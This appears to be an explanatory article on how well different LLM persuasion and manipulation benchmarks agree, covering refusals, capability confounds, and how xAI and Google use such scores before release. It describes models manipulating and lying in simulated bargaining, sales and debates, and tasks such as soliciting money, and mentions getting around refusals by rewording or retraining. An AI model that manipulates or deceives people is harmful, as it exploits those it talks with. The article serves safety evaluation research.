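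Whether a refusal should count as zero depends on what the score is for. Zero is right for estimating what happens when someone makes a plain request to the released model, because a model that refuses to write a scam message has not helped with the scam. But it can understate what the model could do without its safeguards. A user may get around a refusal by rewording the request, and anyone who can download a model can retrain it to refuse less. For these risks, the success rate among the model's genuine attempts is more informative. Developers can also test a model before its final safety training, but outside researchers usually can't.

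Five of the seven academic papers behind the tasks don't mention refusals. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) does automatically measure whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics, whether or not they succeed. Its evaluator agreed with researchers' labels on 84% of messages, with a kappa of 0.66.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The five rational persuasion tasks had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other. The three reliable manipulation tasks had an average correlation of 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the rational tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tasks and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tasks.

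How a task was scored seemed to matter less. Tasks with the same kind of scorer, such as an LLM judge or a persuadee's stated opinion, agreed with each other slightly less than tasks with different kinds did. Replacing the shared persuadee or judge also changed the rankings less than changing the task did. With a Claude model as persuadee, the rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 on Subjective Opinion and 0.83 on Benign Request.

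The evidence for dividing the tasks into rational persuasion and manipulation is weak, though the division is plausible. The researchers tried 18 ways of grouping eight tasks, so the best one could look good by luck. They shuffled the labels many times and counted how often a random grouping separated the tasks as well as the real one. For rational persuasion against manipulation, this happened 3.6% of the time, or 39% after correcting for the number of groupings tried. The gap also shrank by more than half when they set refusals aside, which suggests that much of the division comes from what models are willing to do.

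Other studies also find that results on one task don't carry over to another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often six models manipulated others in simulated settings such as bargaining, sales and debates. Rank correlations between pairs of the first five settings averaged 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling a product. With only six models, each correlation is very imprecise, but the low average matches the nine-task result.

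Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the rewards and how useful manipulation would be. A penalty for lying had the largest effect on how often models lied in bargaining, while the quality of the product mattered most in sales. Researchers who varied only the penalty could therefore conclude that models respond strongly to incentives or barely at all, depending on the setting.

The pattern also appears with human participants. Google DeepMind ran nine studies of harmful manipulation with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, on topics including investments and food supplements. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that a model's success in one domain didn't predict its success in another, and that the AI was least effective on health.

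### How much is general capability

Some of the agreement between tasks may come from general capability rather than persuasiveness, because a capable model follows instructions better, stays on topic and knows more facts, all of which help on most tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each model a capability score, the average of its results on two standard benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions.

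| Task | Type | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulation | −0.57 |

The ranking from the Subjective Opinion task was closer to the capability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion task. The task comes from *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), which reports that its framework's results agree with human evaluations. Both findings can be true, since people may also find more capable models more persuasive. But a developer who already knew a model's benchmark results would learn little from its place in this ranking.

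To see whether two tasks agree beyond what capability explains, the researchers used the partial correlation. With C for the capability score, it is

r_ab·C = (r_ab − r_aC × r_bC) / √((1 − r_aC²) × (1 − r_bC²))

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56. The product of their correlations with capability is almost the same (0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57), so their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is close to zero. Scores on the two tasks were correlated only because more capable models tended to score higher on both.

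False Claim and Reduce Meat show the opposite. Their correlation rises from −0.11 to 0.39 after controlling for capability. False Claim correlates with capability at −0.57 and Reduce Meat at 0.63, which multiply to −0.36, so the numerator of the partial correlation is −0.11 + 0.36 = 0.25. Capable models did well on Reduce Meat but declined more of the False Claim paragraphs, which hid some agreement between the two tasks.

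Across the eight reliable tasks, controlling for capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. Knowledge and clear writing are part of what makes someone persuasive, so this control also removes some real persuasive skill, and we shouldn't conclude that only the remaining 0.15 reflects persuasion.

### Why agreement would not have proved the scores valid

Nobody has a true persuasiveness score for these fifteen models, so the study can't show which task ranks them correctly. Even if all nine rankings had matched, the tasks could still have been measuring capability, or the judge's preference for long answers, rather than persuasiveness. Using the same persuadee and judge for every task should, if anything, make the rankings agree more than they would with different ones.

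Disagreement is more informative, because two reliable tasks that rank the models very differently can't both be measuring one general ability well. Either task could still be an excellent measure of the specific skill it requires. MakeMePay might predict which models are good at soliciting money even if it doesn't predict which would win support for a car ban. To test this, researchers would have to compare MakeMePay scores with what people do when the same models ask them for money.

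The researchers also adapted the tasks and didn't rerun any method in its full original form, so the results apply to the adapted versions. The effect of the token limit on Mislead Debate shows how much such changes can matter. They had human verdicts for only one task, Rationale, where their LLM judge agreed with people 77% of the time.

### Persuasion scores before release

Persuasion scores can affect whether a developer releases a model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

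xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation with MakeMeSay alone. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. Because MakeMeSay is "particularly simple", xAI concluded from this result that the model doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

The near-zero correlation between the three reliable manipulation tasks weakens this reasoning, because it suggests that the tasks differ in more than difficulty. A model that fails an easy task may still succeed at a harder one. For example, it may be bad at steering a conversation towards a secret word but good at asking for money. Refusals caused part of the low correlation, and they matter less here because xAI tested the model without its safeguards. But even with refusals excluded, the average correlation across all the reliable tasks was only 0.34. The 8% was also measured against only one opponent,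 a version of Grok 3 Mini.

Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk being assessed, stating what the model had to do, and reporting refusals separately from success. For fraud, a developer might report that a model attempted 10% of the scams and succeeded in 80% of those attempts. The combined score of 8% would look reassuring, while the 80% would show how much depends on the safeguards. They also recommend publishing how scores correlate with general capability and checking the results with a second judge or persuadee and, where possible, with people.

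Google's tests come closer to this. King describes human studies that separately measure how often a model changes people's minds and how often it uses manipulative tactics, both with and without instructions to manipulate. Google's manipulation tests are based on these studies. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model also stayed below the alert threshold, which Google sets to flag when a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. Based on these results and those for other risks, Google judged the model acceptable to release.

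Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the dangerous level as the ability to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", and calls this definition exploratory. Since success in one domain didn't predict success in another, a model that stayed below this level on investments and health could still reach it in an untested situation.
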